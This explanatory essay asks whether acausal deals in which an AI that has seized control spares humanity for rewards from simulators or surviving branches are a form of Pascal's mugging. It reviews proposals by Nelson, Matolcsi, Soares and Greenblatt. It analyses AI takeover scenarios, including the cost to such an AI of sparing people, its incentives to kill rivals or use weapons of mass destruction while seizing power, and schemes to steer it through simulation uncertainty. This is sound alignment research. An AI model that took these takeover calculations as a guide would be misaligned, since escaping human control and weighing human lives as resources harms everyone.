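# Does the low cost of sparing humanity separate acausal sparing deals from Pascal's mugging?

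## What are Pascal's mugging and the acausal case for sparing humanity?

An acausal sparing deal is a hypothetical bargain between an AI that has taken over the world and another party it can never contact. The AI leaves humans alive, and the other party, having predicted this, uses some of its resources for whatever the AI wants. The other party might be a branch of humanity that kept control of its machines, an alien civilisation, or the builders of a simulation in which the AI is unknowingly running. Some writers on AI risk think such deals give humanity a fair chance of surviving a takeover by an indifferent AI. Critics object that an AI willing to act for rewards from unseen parties would also obey any stranger who claimed hidden powers and promised enough. Philosophers call this weakness Pascal's mugging. Defenders answer that the comparison fails because the AI gives up so little by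 sparing humans, perhaps one planet out of everything it could reach, that an ordinary chance of an ordinary reward would justify it.

### Expected value and the mugger's arithmetic

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5, so someone who goes by expected value would buy it for £4 but not for £6. Philosophers usually replace money with utility, a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the available action with the highest total. The rule sets no minimum probability, so even a one in a trillion chance can determine the choice if the prize is large enough.

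In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky showed how a stranger might exploit this. The stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

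A sensible listener gives the threat a very low probability, but Yudkowsky worried that a standard method of setting such probabilities does not make it low enough. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, gives each hypothesis a starting probability of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Complicated stories therefore start out very improbable, but a story can involve a huge number without being complicated. If each extra arrow added ten bits to the program, for example, it would divide the probability by 1,024. Going from one arrow to two multiplies the number of victims by about 282 billion, and adding a third multiplies it by far more. The threatened loss, weighted by its probability, would therefore grow with every arrow the stranger added.

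LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* entry classes the case as a finite analogue of Pascal's wager, which holds that one should live as a believer because even a slim chance of infinite reward outweighs anything one gives up on earth. A familiar reply is that there are many possible gods, some of whom reward the opposite conduct, and that their infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky saw that this reply fails when the stakes are finite. If paying the stranger is even minutely more likely to save the victims than to doom them, that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 outweighs everything else the agent cares about. From the start, he was also thinking about AI. A person would dismiss the stranger, but an AI that actually followed this rule would have no instinct to stop it from paying, so someone could take its money even by making the threat as a joke. Yudkowsky had no solution, but wrote that he would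 sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than give up the five dollars.

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times the amount. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, which makes the offer worth a tenth of a livre, so he declines. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the amount. At the same odds, 20,000 livres would be worth 20, twice what the wallet holds, but Pascal replies that he finds the promise less credible as the sum grows, because he doubts that the man has that much money.

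So the mugger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can work magic. This time, before naming a figure, he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has such powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then makes his offer in happy days of life. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, which the mugger labels one util.

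- A promise of 10 quadrillion utils: 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 0, a fair deal.
- A promise of 1,000 quadrillion utils: 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99, a large surplus.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

The mugger's argument depends mostly on the order of his questions. Pascal's earlier defence was to let his credence fall as the promise rose, and Baumann (2009) remarked in *Counting on numbers*, a reply to the dialogue, that the mugger never objects to it. Pascal gives up that defence when he commits himself to a single figure for every possible promise. Keeping it would have been harder than it looks, because to be safe against any offer, his credence in a promise of N utils would have to stay below 1/N for every N. The mugger can easily add a zero to N, and each one lowers that limit tenfold while Pascal's evidence stays the same. It isn't obvious what would justify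 the extra certainty that the mugger is lying. If someone can conjure up 10¹⁶ happy days by magic, 10¹⁸ may not be much harder for him.

Bostrom's Pascal also has unusual preferences. He counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit on value and no aversion to risk. His utility is linear, meaning that each additional day is worth as much to him as the last, and several proposed remedies for mugging start by rejecting this assumption.

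A Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff makes expected-value reasoning favour handing something over to a stranger with no credible claim. People often use the term more loosely, but the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry notes that high stakes are not enough, since the probability must also be very small. It gives voting in an election as an everyday argument that does not plausibly count as a mugging. Whether sparing deals are Pascal's muggings therefore depends on the AI's chance of being rewarded and how large the reward must be to make up for that chance. A surface resemblance also helps explain why people make the comparison. Yudkowsky's mugger claims to act from outside a simulated world, and in one version of the sparing deal, whoever rewards the AI is also outside the simulation.

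### Trade between parties who never meet

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. For example, two civilisations might be so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One wants as many libraries as possible to exist, the other wants as many gardens as possible, and neither minds where they are. Each has a spare plot of land. Building what it wants there would be worth 10 to the owner, while building what the other side wants would be worth 30 to the other side, perhaps because the soil suits it. If both build for each other, each gives up 10 and gains 30, ending up 20 ahead. Each may understand minds well enough to predict how the other will decide. If so, and if each follows the rule of building for the other only if the other would do the same, both will build for each other.

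Whether a rational agent would go through with this depends on its decision theory, its rule for comparing actions. A causal reasoner counts only what its action causes, and nothing it builds affects the distant civilisation. Whatever that civilisation does with its plot, keeping its own plot is worth 10 more to the causal reasoner, so it declines.

An evidential reasoner asks what it should expect the world to be like given how it acts. If the distant civilisation thinks much as it does, its own decision to build is evidence that the other side is building too. Suppose the other side is 90 per cent likely to build if it builds, and 10 per cent likely if it does not. Relative to what the plot already yields, building is worth 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 and keeping the plot is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the evidential reasoner builds. With these payoffs, it builds whenever the gap between the two probabilities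 is wider than one third. If the other side were 90 per cent likely to build regardless, the evidential reasoner would keep its plot and probably still benefit from what the other side built.

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from before it learned which situation it is in, and follows that policy even when what it has since learned shows that doing so will leave it worse off. In the example of the two plots, it will usually agree with the evidential reasoner. The two can disagree if there is only one plot and a coin toss decides who gets it. Suppose the winner can give up 10 to provide the loser with 30. Before the toss, a mutual policy of giving is worth +10 to each side on average, since each side loses 10 half the time and gains 30 the other half. After the toss, an evidential reasoner that has won keeps everything, because giving would now lose it 10 and bring back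 nothing, while an updateless reasoner that has won still gives, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss.

Sparing deals have a roughly similar structure, with control of the future at stake instead of the plot. Either humanity or an AI that does not share its aims could win, and the winner will know that it has won by the time it has to keep its side of the deal. If the other outcome is only something that might have happened, only an updateless winner has a reason to do so. An evidential reasoner also has something to gain if the other outcome is real somewhere and the other party is acting there.

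Many participants in this debate think the other outcomes are real. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, a quantum event with two possible results has both, each in a separate branch of reality. Branches differ in weight, which is called their measure. "Measure" also refers to the weight of distant regions of a very large universe, or of simulated worlds inside it.

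Measure differs from probability in the sense of someone's uncertainty. A person who has not looked up the billionth digit of pi should give about a one in ten chance that it is a 7, even though the digit is the same in every branch. With a quantum coin, the observer's uncertainty is 50 per cent and heads also comes up in branches with half the measure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the most prominent critic of sparing deals, has applied this distinction to humanity's prospects. Someone can think there is a 20 per cent chance that people will build a safe superintelligence without thinking that they do so in 20 per cent of the branches that start from today. An AI looking for trading partners in other branches needs to know the measure of the branches that contain them, which it cannot learn from a forecaster's uncertainty alone.

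### How the sparing idea developed

The proposal began as a deterrent that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In his story, it is 2040, and people have either built a friendly AI or accidentally released a rogue one. The rogue AI wants only to calculate some quantity C to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson suggested that someone make a public promise in 2007. If people build the friendly AI, the person who made the promise will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs and observations, and will run the copy until it thinks it is about to destroy mankind. If the copy goes ahead, he will shut it down before it gets its answer. If it finds a harmless way to do the calculation instead, he will let it finish. A real rogue AI would have read the promise on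 the internet and would not know whether it was the original or the copy.

Nelson added a second promise because he might not have thought of the best one himself. He would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as though he had made that one.

On his blog, which includes the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he wrote that December that the plan had a small but not negligible chance of working and might be worth trying given the stakes. That probability matters to the humans deciding whether to make a promise. The Pascal's mugging objection concerns a different probability, the one the AI assigns to being rewarded.

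Nelson also listed reasons an AI might be impossible to deter. It might destroy the world before considering whether the world was simulated. Its makers might have given it an axiom that its surroundings are real. It might care only about things outside any simulation, or refuse on principle to be manipulated through rewards and punishments. He considered some of these AIs irrational, including the one with the axiom, arguing that AIs in that position would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the simulation hypothesis seriously. That is an updateless standard, or close to one, because it judges the AI's conduct across all the situations it might be in. He did not extend this criticism to the AI that refuses manipulation on principle.

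In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga considered a human case in which Dr. Evil is about to carry out an attack when he learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it backs down. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell which of the two he is, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not give in.

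The simulation argument of Bostrom (2003) strengthens doubts of this kind. A technologically mature civilisation could probably run vast numbers of simulated minds. If someone knows that most minds with experiences like theirs are simulated, and has no evidence about which kind they are, then by a principle of indifference they should think they are probably simulated too. Bostrom applied this idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, summarises it as an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation trying to behave in ways the simulators will reward. Bostrom placed the idea among the methods for limiting what an AI can do, but according to a chapter summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he also thought the AI's uncertainty about being in a simulation might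 upset an otherwise workable scheme for controlling it with rewards.

Alexey Turchin later took up Nelson's proposal in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he wrote in the hope that an AI would read it.

By 2022, it was common enough to hope that an AI might leave humanity a few stars, because certain decision theories favour cooperation, that Soares wrote against the idea. He argued that an agent following these theories cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and that people who build one by mistake have usually given it no such incentive. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, answered that Soares had refuted the weaker versions of the idea but had not addressed the strongest.

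In Matolcsi's version, if humans build a superintelligence that shares their aims and settle a large part of the universe, they use a small fraction of it to simulate civilisations that are about to build AI. When a simulated AI takes over, they watch what it does. It passes if it prevents the rise of dangerous rivals, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it can never harm them. It must do this early, before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets planets in the real universe, ten in his example for the one it left to the humans, while an AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on. Matolcsi says that this is not a threat, and he rejects schemes that would torture an uncooperative AI. He says he would put a lot of his own resources into the scheme if he lives to see that future, and he published the post mainly so that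 a future AI would have evidence that people like him exist.

The reward he describes could also appeal to AIs that Nelson's might not. Nelson's rogue AI wanted the result of a calculation, which a simulated machine can produce as well as a real one. But a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an indifferent AI, wants as many paperclips as possible and may see no value in simulated ones. It can, however, use planets outside the simulation.

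### Trading partner or test subject

Matolcsi regards his proposal as basically the same thing as acausal trade. He finds it easier to think about in terms of simulations, and he values the language of trade mainly as a reminder that the rescue requires the humans who win to give up planets they could have filled with something better. However, the two descriptions require different things of the AI.

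In the trade version, the AI may be quite certain that its world is real. A trading partner elsewhere predicts that the AI will spare its humans, and in return uses its own resources to make paperclips or whatever else the AI values. The AI will never see these paperclips, so it must care about things beyond its reach. It must also reason in an evidential or updateless way, because sparing humans does not cause the partner to do anything. The partner has to work out what an AI it has never met would want, and Soares doubts that surviving humans could do this.

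In the simulation version, whoever offers the reward runs the AI and can inspect its goals. Even an AI that reasons causally has a motive to spare the humans, because doing so causes the reward if it is in the simulation. If it is outside, it gives up a planet and gets no reward. The AI must therefore be unsure where it is and have a goal that a reward in the outer world can serve. This uncertainty may not last. Matolcsi expects an AI that conquers a universe to grow more confident that nobody would simulate anything so large, so he wants it to commit to sparing humanity early, while it is still unsure.

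The probability that invites comparison with Pascal's mugging is therefore a different quantity in each version. For an AI that may be a test subject, it is the credence that its world is a simulation whose builders reward mercy. For an AI that trades with other branches, it is the measure of trading partners that would reward it if and only if it spared its humans.

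## How is a low price supposed to keep the deal from being a mugging?

One reader of Matolcsi's post objected that an AI which accepted its argument would fall for Pascal's muggings in general, and that others would learn to exploit such an AI long before it could take over the world. Matolcsi told another critic that he wants only to trade the AIs a slice of the universe he would own if humanity won, not to mug them. A fuller answer is that an AI gives up little by sparing humanity, and an agent can accept good odds on a small stake without being the sort of agent that hands its wallet to Pascal's mugger.

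### The argument step by step

Matolcsi and those who agree with him make this case in pieces across the post and a long comment thread. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion. The price, c, is the share of the AI's reachable resources that it gives up. The payment, V, is what the payer spends on the AI's goals, measured in the same unit. If both sides control about one universe, c = 0.01 means the AI gives up a hundredth of a universe.

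1. The price is tiny. The figure that recurs in the thread is a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe or less, which mainly reflects how long the humans would delay the AI's expansion.
2. A payer that controls a similar amount can therefore offer many times the price out of a small part of its wealth.
3. If the payment is many times the price, the AI comes out ahead on average even when payment is fairly unlikely. It breaks even when the probability of payment is c/V.
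4. The AI's actual probability of being paid is higher than c/V, and is not tiny.
5. The AI therefore gains by sparing humanity, and its reasons involve neither a tiny probability nor an astronomical payoff.

Matolcsi estimates how many people would have to contribute. Suppose humanity survives and everyone alive today gets an equal share of the universe. Eighty people would then own a hundred-millionth of it, and by giving up everything they owned, they could match what an AI gives up by sparing humanity in one other world of the same size. He adds that it would take somewhat more than 80, because humanity may lose more often than it wins and the AI should come out clearly ahead. If humanity wins in one branch out of ten, for instance, people in each winning branch have to compensate the AIs in nine losing ones. That takes 720 people's shares for the AIs to break even and 7,200 to give them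 ten times what they gave up, which is still fewer than one person in a million.

Both sides can gain because they value the Earth differently. To an AI with linear utility, the Earth is one planet's worth of raw material that another planet could replace. Matolcsi says he would give up a galaxy in a world where humans win to keep the Earth in a world where they lose.

A critic in the thread doubted that any scheme could improve on ordinary bargaining theory. If Alice and Bob would otherwise fight over a pie, and Bob would win with a small probability p, they may agree to give Bob a share of roughly p. By that reasoning, humanity's share might keep people alive for another year rather than another billion. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted the reasoning but thought a very small share could be enough. Greenblatt guessed that a hundred-millionth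 of expected resources would stop an AI from killing everyone, so even a party in a very weak position could bargain for that much.

All of this concerns how much the payer is able to pay. Even if the AI knows the price c exactly, it can work out only how likely payment has to be for the deal to be worth taking, not how likely payment is.

### Ten planets for one

The post's example offers the AI ten planets for sparing the humans. If p is the AI's credence that it is in a simulation whose builders would honour that offer, sparing them gains it 10p planets on average and loses it 1 − p. The gain and loss are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

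Matolcsi does not state that break-even probability, but it follows from his offer. He expects the AI's credence to be well above it, because he thinks the AI would find the simulation more likely than not. At a credence of one half, the AI would on average gain five planets and lose half a planet. In the trade version, where the AI is sure its world is real and gives up its planet in every case, the break-even probability is 1/10, which makes little practical difference.

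He would also vary the reward with how the AI treated humanity. He would give two planets to an AI that left some human population alive in freedom, and would deduct from the full ten in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over. An AI that also improved the Earth in ways its inhabitants did not mind could earn another ten. If the AI still gives up one planet, the break-even credence is 1/3 for the two-planet reward and 1/21 for the twenty-planet one. An AI that gave itself a 20 per cent chance of being in the simulation would accept the standard ten-planet offer but refuse the two-planet one.

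The size of a planet plays no part in this calculation. Ten galaxies for one galaxy would also break even at 1/11, and so would ten livres for one. The offer is attractive at ordinary odds because of the ratio of payment to price, and a low price matters because it lets the payer offer a generous ratio. A civilisation with a universe to spend will hardly notice ten planets. If the AI had to give up half its universe, the same civilisation could pay at most twice what the AI gave up, and in the trade version the AI would need to be at least 50 per cent sure of payment. Matolcsi accepts Soares's point that nobody can buy half a universe for less than half a universe, and says this is why he asks for only one planet.

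### Fractions of a universe

Soares's first response to the post shows how much the deal depends on what the AI has to give up. He had read the post quickly and thought the AI was supposed to give up its whole universe. He wrote that if humanity survived in one Everett branch out of a billion, the AI would do better to keep the universe it already had, even if the survivors gave it everything in their branch. Greenblatt pointed out that the AI would give up only one planet. Soares then added a correction to his comment saying that this made the deal worthwhile, without changing his estimate of humanity's chances or of what the survivors owned.

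In the same exchange, Greenblatt described the AI's choice in fractions of a universe. If it ignores what humans want, it gets one universe. If it keeps them alive and happy, it gives up less than a hundred-millionth of that universe and receives, on average, a millionth of a universe somewhere else. It therefore expects to receive at least 100 times what it gives up, and ends up with about 1.000001 universes. Greenblatt made the offer generous to avoid arguments about whether it was enough, and said that much less would probably do. His example shows that humans could make a good offer, but he assumed that the AI was confident they would honor it and that the two universes had equal measure.

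Soares agreed in reply that humans are offering something worth more than nothing if the AI's expected gain exceeds the resources needed to preserve them. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and devotes 1/Y of its resources there to the AI's goals, that expected gain is 1/(X × Y) of a universe. He had further objections about who else might be bidding.

Greenblatt then proposed figures that do not take the payer's existence for granted. He supposed, conservatively in his view, that evolved life of any kind controls about 1 per cent of all measure, and that it would spend a millionth of its resources on saving other species from AIs. In Soares's terms, X is 100 and Y is a million, so the expected payment is a hundred-millionth of a universe. Greenblatt thought this would buy a lot. But it only equals the upper limit he had put on the price, and at that price the AI is indifferent between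 taking the deal and refusing it. The AI gains only if the price is lower or the expected payment is larger. If the price is a billionth of a universe, the expected payment is ten times the price. If evolved life controls half of all measure, which was Greenblatt's first guess elsewhere in the thread, the expected payment is 50 times the upper limit. Whether even 1 per cent is a fair estimate is a separate dispute.

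The table compares these offers with the last one Pascal received from Bostrom's mugger.

| Offer | Price | Probability of payment | Payment | Payment ÷ price | Expected payment ÷ expected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugger's final offer | 1 util (10 livres) | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1,000 quadrillion utils | 10¹⁸ | 100 |
| Ten planets for one | 1 planet, if the world is real | Over 1/2 claimed, 1/11 needed | 10 planets | 10 | Over 10 |
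| Confident AI, humans as payers | Under 1/100 million of a universe | Near certainty, by assumption | 1/million of a universe | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| Evolved life as payer | 1/100 million of a universe | 1% (measure) | 1/million of a universe | 100 | 1 |

An AI that looked only at the last column would find the mugger about as good a trading partner as the humans in Greenblatt's first example, since each returns about 100 times the price on average, and much better than evolved life. The cases differ in the columns for probability and for payment divided by price. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger has to offer 10¹⁸ times the price, while a payer whom the AI finds reasonably credible only has to offer 10 or 100 times.

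### Muggers also ask for little

The price is also small in the table's first row. Pascal's wallet holds the equivalent of one happy day, and Yudkowsky's stranger wants only five dollars. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story as a dialogue, in which Pascal tells his friend Arnauld that the stranger promised him 1,000 quadrillion happy days "just for giving him my wallet". He mentions the low price as part of what made the offer so good. A mugger benefits from asking for little, because someone who won't miss the money has less reason to think hard about the odds. If a small price were enough to show that an offer was not a mugging, neither of the two standard examples would count as one.

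The AI's expected profit doesn't distinguish the sparing deal from Pascal's mugging, because Pascal also gave up his wallet for an expected surplus of 99 utils. Defenders of the deal sometimes rely on that profit anyway. When one commenter said that people would have to build an AI specially to be muggable in this way, another replied that there was no mugging, because the trade gets the AI more resources in expectation. Calling the arrangement a trade doesn't distinguish it either. When Pascal asks whether the bargain is legitimate, Bostrom's mugger tells him to think of it as foreign trade, since his currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension.

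The commenter who had complained about muggable AIs was not satisfied either, and compared the proposal to a rigged bet. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it, and only then offers 99 to 1 on heads. The odds are excellent, but someone who knows the result would be unlikely to offer them if the coin had come up heads. In the simulation version of the deal, the builders know which world is real and the AI does not. This is a good reason for the AI to lower its estimate of being paid, and the ratio of payment to price determines how far that estimate can fall before the deal fails. If the AI is offered ten planets for one, the deal fails only when its credence that it will be paid drops below 1/11.

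### The ceiling on payment

In Bostrom's story, Pascal was safe while he could doubt that the mugger had enough money. He got into trouble after the mugger claimed he could supply any finite amount of money or utility. A surviving branch of humanity cannot claim this, because it owns at most the universe it can reach. If sparing humanity takes few resources, the branch can make a good offer that stays far below that limit.

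The limit is important because the humans, like Baumann's mugger, would adjust the payment to the probability. Matolcsi calls ten planets a made-up number and proposes that the surviving humans settle the real one later, along with the number of simulations, once they have worked out how likely an AI would think it was that humanity could succeed. If the chance looks poor, Matolcsi says they should commit more resources. With unlimited resources, they could offer enough for any probability above zero. With one universe, they can offer at most V = 1, where the break-even probability is c, so they cannot make up the difference if the AI thinks payment is less likely than that.

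The same limit keeps the AI from losing much on a bad bet. If nobody can provide more than one universe, an AI that assigns an offer Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion will give up at most one 10-quadrillionth of its own universe to accept it. The AI in Yudkowsky's original post has no such limit, and he asked how much the "mere Earth" would count in its calculations against a tiny probability of 3^^^^3 lives. The limit also stops a regress that he described in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) as worse than losing five dollars to a mugger. Scenarios with probabilities of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would dominate all of the agent's decisions, and even less likely scenarios with even larger populations would dominate those scenarios in turn.

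But the lower the price, the less the ceiling rules out. The payment can never be more than 1/c times the price, and that figure grows as c shrinks. With the price at a hundred-millionth of a universe, the break-even probability depends on how much the payer is willing to spend:

- a millionth of its universe: 1 in 100;
- a thousandth of its universe: 1 in 100,000;
- the whole of its universe: 1 in 100 million.

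The defenders' argument describes the first of these cases. The last is about as likely as winning a national lottery, and the deal is still favourable at any lower price. Matolcsi counts this as a strength. He writes that someone who thinks humanity very unlikely to succeed has a weaker case against him than they might expect, because they would have to posit astronomically low probabilities for his conclusion to fail. That is a reasonable reply to a pessimist about humanity's chances, but it also means that the AI in his argument would keep accepting the deal at very small probabilities if the payment rose to match, which is what worries people about muggings.

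Soares supplied the figures for an extreme case, though he was making a different point. He argued that if humanity's survival depended on 75 quantum coin tosses all landing the right way, the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the people in the losing branches, even if they spent everything they had. The surviving branches would have a measure of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²², and he chose 75 tosses because that is the point where a whole universe is no longer enough to buy a star. An AI with linear utility would still sell a star at any probability above that, so it would accept some offers nearly four million times less likely to be fulfilled than the one for which Pascal gave up his wallet. It would be promised about 4 × 10²² times what it gave up, a larger multiple than the mugger promised. Everyone involved would be trading real matter, and nobody would offer more than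 they owned.

In the simulation version, the ceiling on the reward may also be higher than one universe, because the builders' world may be much larger than the one the AI can see. Matolcsi suggests that humans could use this by running some simulations with an Earth like ours in a far smaller cosmos. An AI would then suspect that its own universe was small compared with the one outside, and would try to please the simulators for a small share of theirs. Measured in universes the size of the AI's own, that reward has no obvious upper limit. A commenter doubted the plan, expecting that an AI would have to give more in return to worlds with more measure. Matolcsi's ten planets do not depend on this plan, but an AI that reasoned this way would be closer to Pascal's position in the alley, where nothing limits the resources the stranger can claim to have.

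A low price cannot separate a sparing deal from a mugging, then, since both are cheap. A limit on payment does better because it sets a minimum probability at which the AI will deal, but with a price of one star, that minimum is far below the chance Pascal gave the mugger. The distinction therefore has to rest on the probability of payment. At 1 in 11, or even 1 in 100, few people would call the deal a mugging, and a low price lets a payer make a worthwhile offer at those odds without spending much. A defender who falls back on saying that the AI should spare humanity even at one chance in ten million, because it costs so little, has changed the argument, which was meant to show that the AI did not need to act on a tiny probability.

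## How small is the price, and when does it stop being small?

The estimates so far of what an AI gives up by sparing humanity are one planet and a hundred-millionth of a universe. The second is more than 18 orders of magnitude larger, mostly because it includes the loss from delay. An AI that keeps the Earth habitable gives up very little matter, but it may start expanding into space later than it could have. It could lose far more than a planet if it also has to pass up the quickest ways of seizing power and then share the Earth with a species that has already built one dangerous AI.

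### Matter and sunlight

As raw material, the Earth is worth almost nothing to an AI that can reach other galaxies. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of everything reachable. That implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has the mass of 100 billion Suns, the Earth makes up about two parts in 10²⁷ of their total mass.

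Once the AI has surrounded the Sun with collectors, sparing the Earth means giving up some sunlight, because the AI would have to leave a gap. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculated in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. He calls this a share of the AI's income, which is right for an AI that owns one star. For an AI that owns 15 billion galaxies, the share is closer to 3 × 10⁻³¹.

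Keeping people alive would take even less. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone now living. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He agrees that sparing humanity would take little energy, but denies that an indifferent AI would give up even that much, any more than a billionaire would hand over $77 for something he did not want.

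The AI might also want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the Sun as material for computers, notes that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth. An AI that dismantled it would have to supply the Earth with light some other way. But leaving the whole star alone would mean giving up less than one part in 10²¹ of what the AI could reach, so the sacrifice is small even if the deal covers both the Earth and the Sun.

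### Delay

The AI would lose much more from delay. Matolcsi accepts that an AI with no regard for human life might do best by turning the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. An AI that spared people would have to build its industry more slowly or somewhere else, and Ord estimates that each year of delay would lose it three galaxies. On the same assumption about the mass of a galaxy, ten planets would make up for only about three billionths of a second of delay.

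The ten-planet offer therefore suits only an AI that doesn't mind waiting. Greenblatt made this criticism in the comments on Matolcsi's post, saying the relevant scale of payment was a billionth or a ten-millionth of the payer's resources rather than a few planets. Matolcsi had already proposed that if the payers find that an AI cares about the stars it would lose through delay, they should work out how much it expects to lose and promise it significantly more.

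The loss would be greater if alien civilisations were expanding towards the Earth, because they would take some of the space that the AI was late to reach. Matolcsi thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common, one would already have conquered the Earth. He concludes that a year's delay reduces what the AI gets by at most one part in 100 million. He doesn't show his working, and the limit should perhaps be three times higher, because a sphere that loses one part in 100 million of its radius loses three parts in 100 million of its volume. Anyone compensating the AI with a wide margin could ignore the difference.

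Sparing humanity might not delay the AI by as much as a year. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would want to think for some time before launching probes it might lose control of, and could build its industry on Mars in the meantime. One commenter proposed moving everyone to a trillion-ton space station, so that the AI could dismantle the Earth at once and build people a new one a few thousand years later.

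Greenblatt gave lower figures a year later in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be under a year. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt himself estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and thinks that preserving the Earth's environment as well would probably still take less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their brains, might use a trillionth.

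The option that uses the fewest resources may not be the one the AI's trading partner wants. Greenblatt counts uploading as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection. Matolcsi would give two planets instead of ten for uploads, and only if they had experiences like those of the people they replaced. A partner that rewarded every form of survival equally would give the AI a reason to scan everyone and use the planet for something else.

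Another commenter on Matolcsi's post thought the whole scheme would fail because niceness stops the AI from making its computing as efficient as possible, and each further constraint, such as keeping the Earth habitable, quickly turns the trade into a loss. The commenter doesn't estimate the loss, though, and the conclusion depends on its size. If the constraint lasts for a year and affects one planet, the loss is the delay already counted. For the trade to fail, the AI would have to lose more from the constraint than it was offered in return, and it is hard to see how a rule about one planet would cause such a loss once the AI had factories elsewhere.

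Greenblatt describes two situations in which an AI would lose much more by delaying. In the first, the AI is impatient. If it values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200 of the total value, which is 50 million times the loss from the lost galaxies. He adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover and would be more willing to make deals with humans. In the second, several AIs that cannot coordinate are in a race. An AI that slowed down for the sake of humans could lose a substantial share of everything to its competitors, even if the delay was short by cosmic standards.

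### Living humans as a threat

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disputed the low estimate. He first argued that an AI that could not convert the Earth into an ideal base would lose a "non-trivial fraction of the future". Matolcsi answered that he would be surprised by more than a year's delay. Habryka then agreed that an AI whose victory was guaranteed might not lose very much by sparing humanity, though he still thought it would lose too much for this to be worthwhile. He said much of the loss came from the threat to that victory, because someone might build a hostile AI, or an asteroid might hit, during each extra year spent on an unconverted Earth.

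This objection is stronger than the one about delay, because the AI has so much to lose. If sparing humans adds one chance in a million that the AI loses its universe, the expected loss is a millionth of a universe, 100 times Matolcsi's limit for a year's delay. To keep the expected loss within that limit, the AI must be confident that living humans add less than one chance in 100 million to its risk of defeat. Neither side in the exchange tried to estimate that added risk.

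The deal lets an AI watch people and intervene when it has to prevent the rise of rivals, which reduces what it gives up by sparing them. Matolcsi also said he couldn't see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in a takeover. Killing people may also be risky. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt suggests that an AI might do better to kill fewer people while it still needs human allies, although he also thinks that an AI without total dominance might improve its chances of keeping power by exterminating most humans.

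An AI that had been in control for a century could probably be confident to one part in 100 million that the humans it was watching posed no threat. An AI in its first week of control is much less likely to be that confident, and all the humans might be dead by the time it was.

### Before the AI has won

Sparing humanity requires the largest sacrifice from an AI while its bid for power could still fail. Matolcsi concedes that the fastest and surest route to power might involve weapons of mass destruction, and that his scheme would not stop an AI from using them, because the planets he would deduct for deaths are negligible compared with a better chance of getting a universe. He expects only that the AI would avoid pointless killing. It would probably not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it would bomb the United States if that helped it win.

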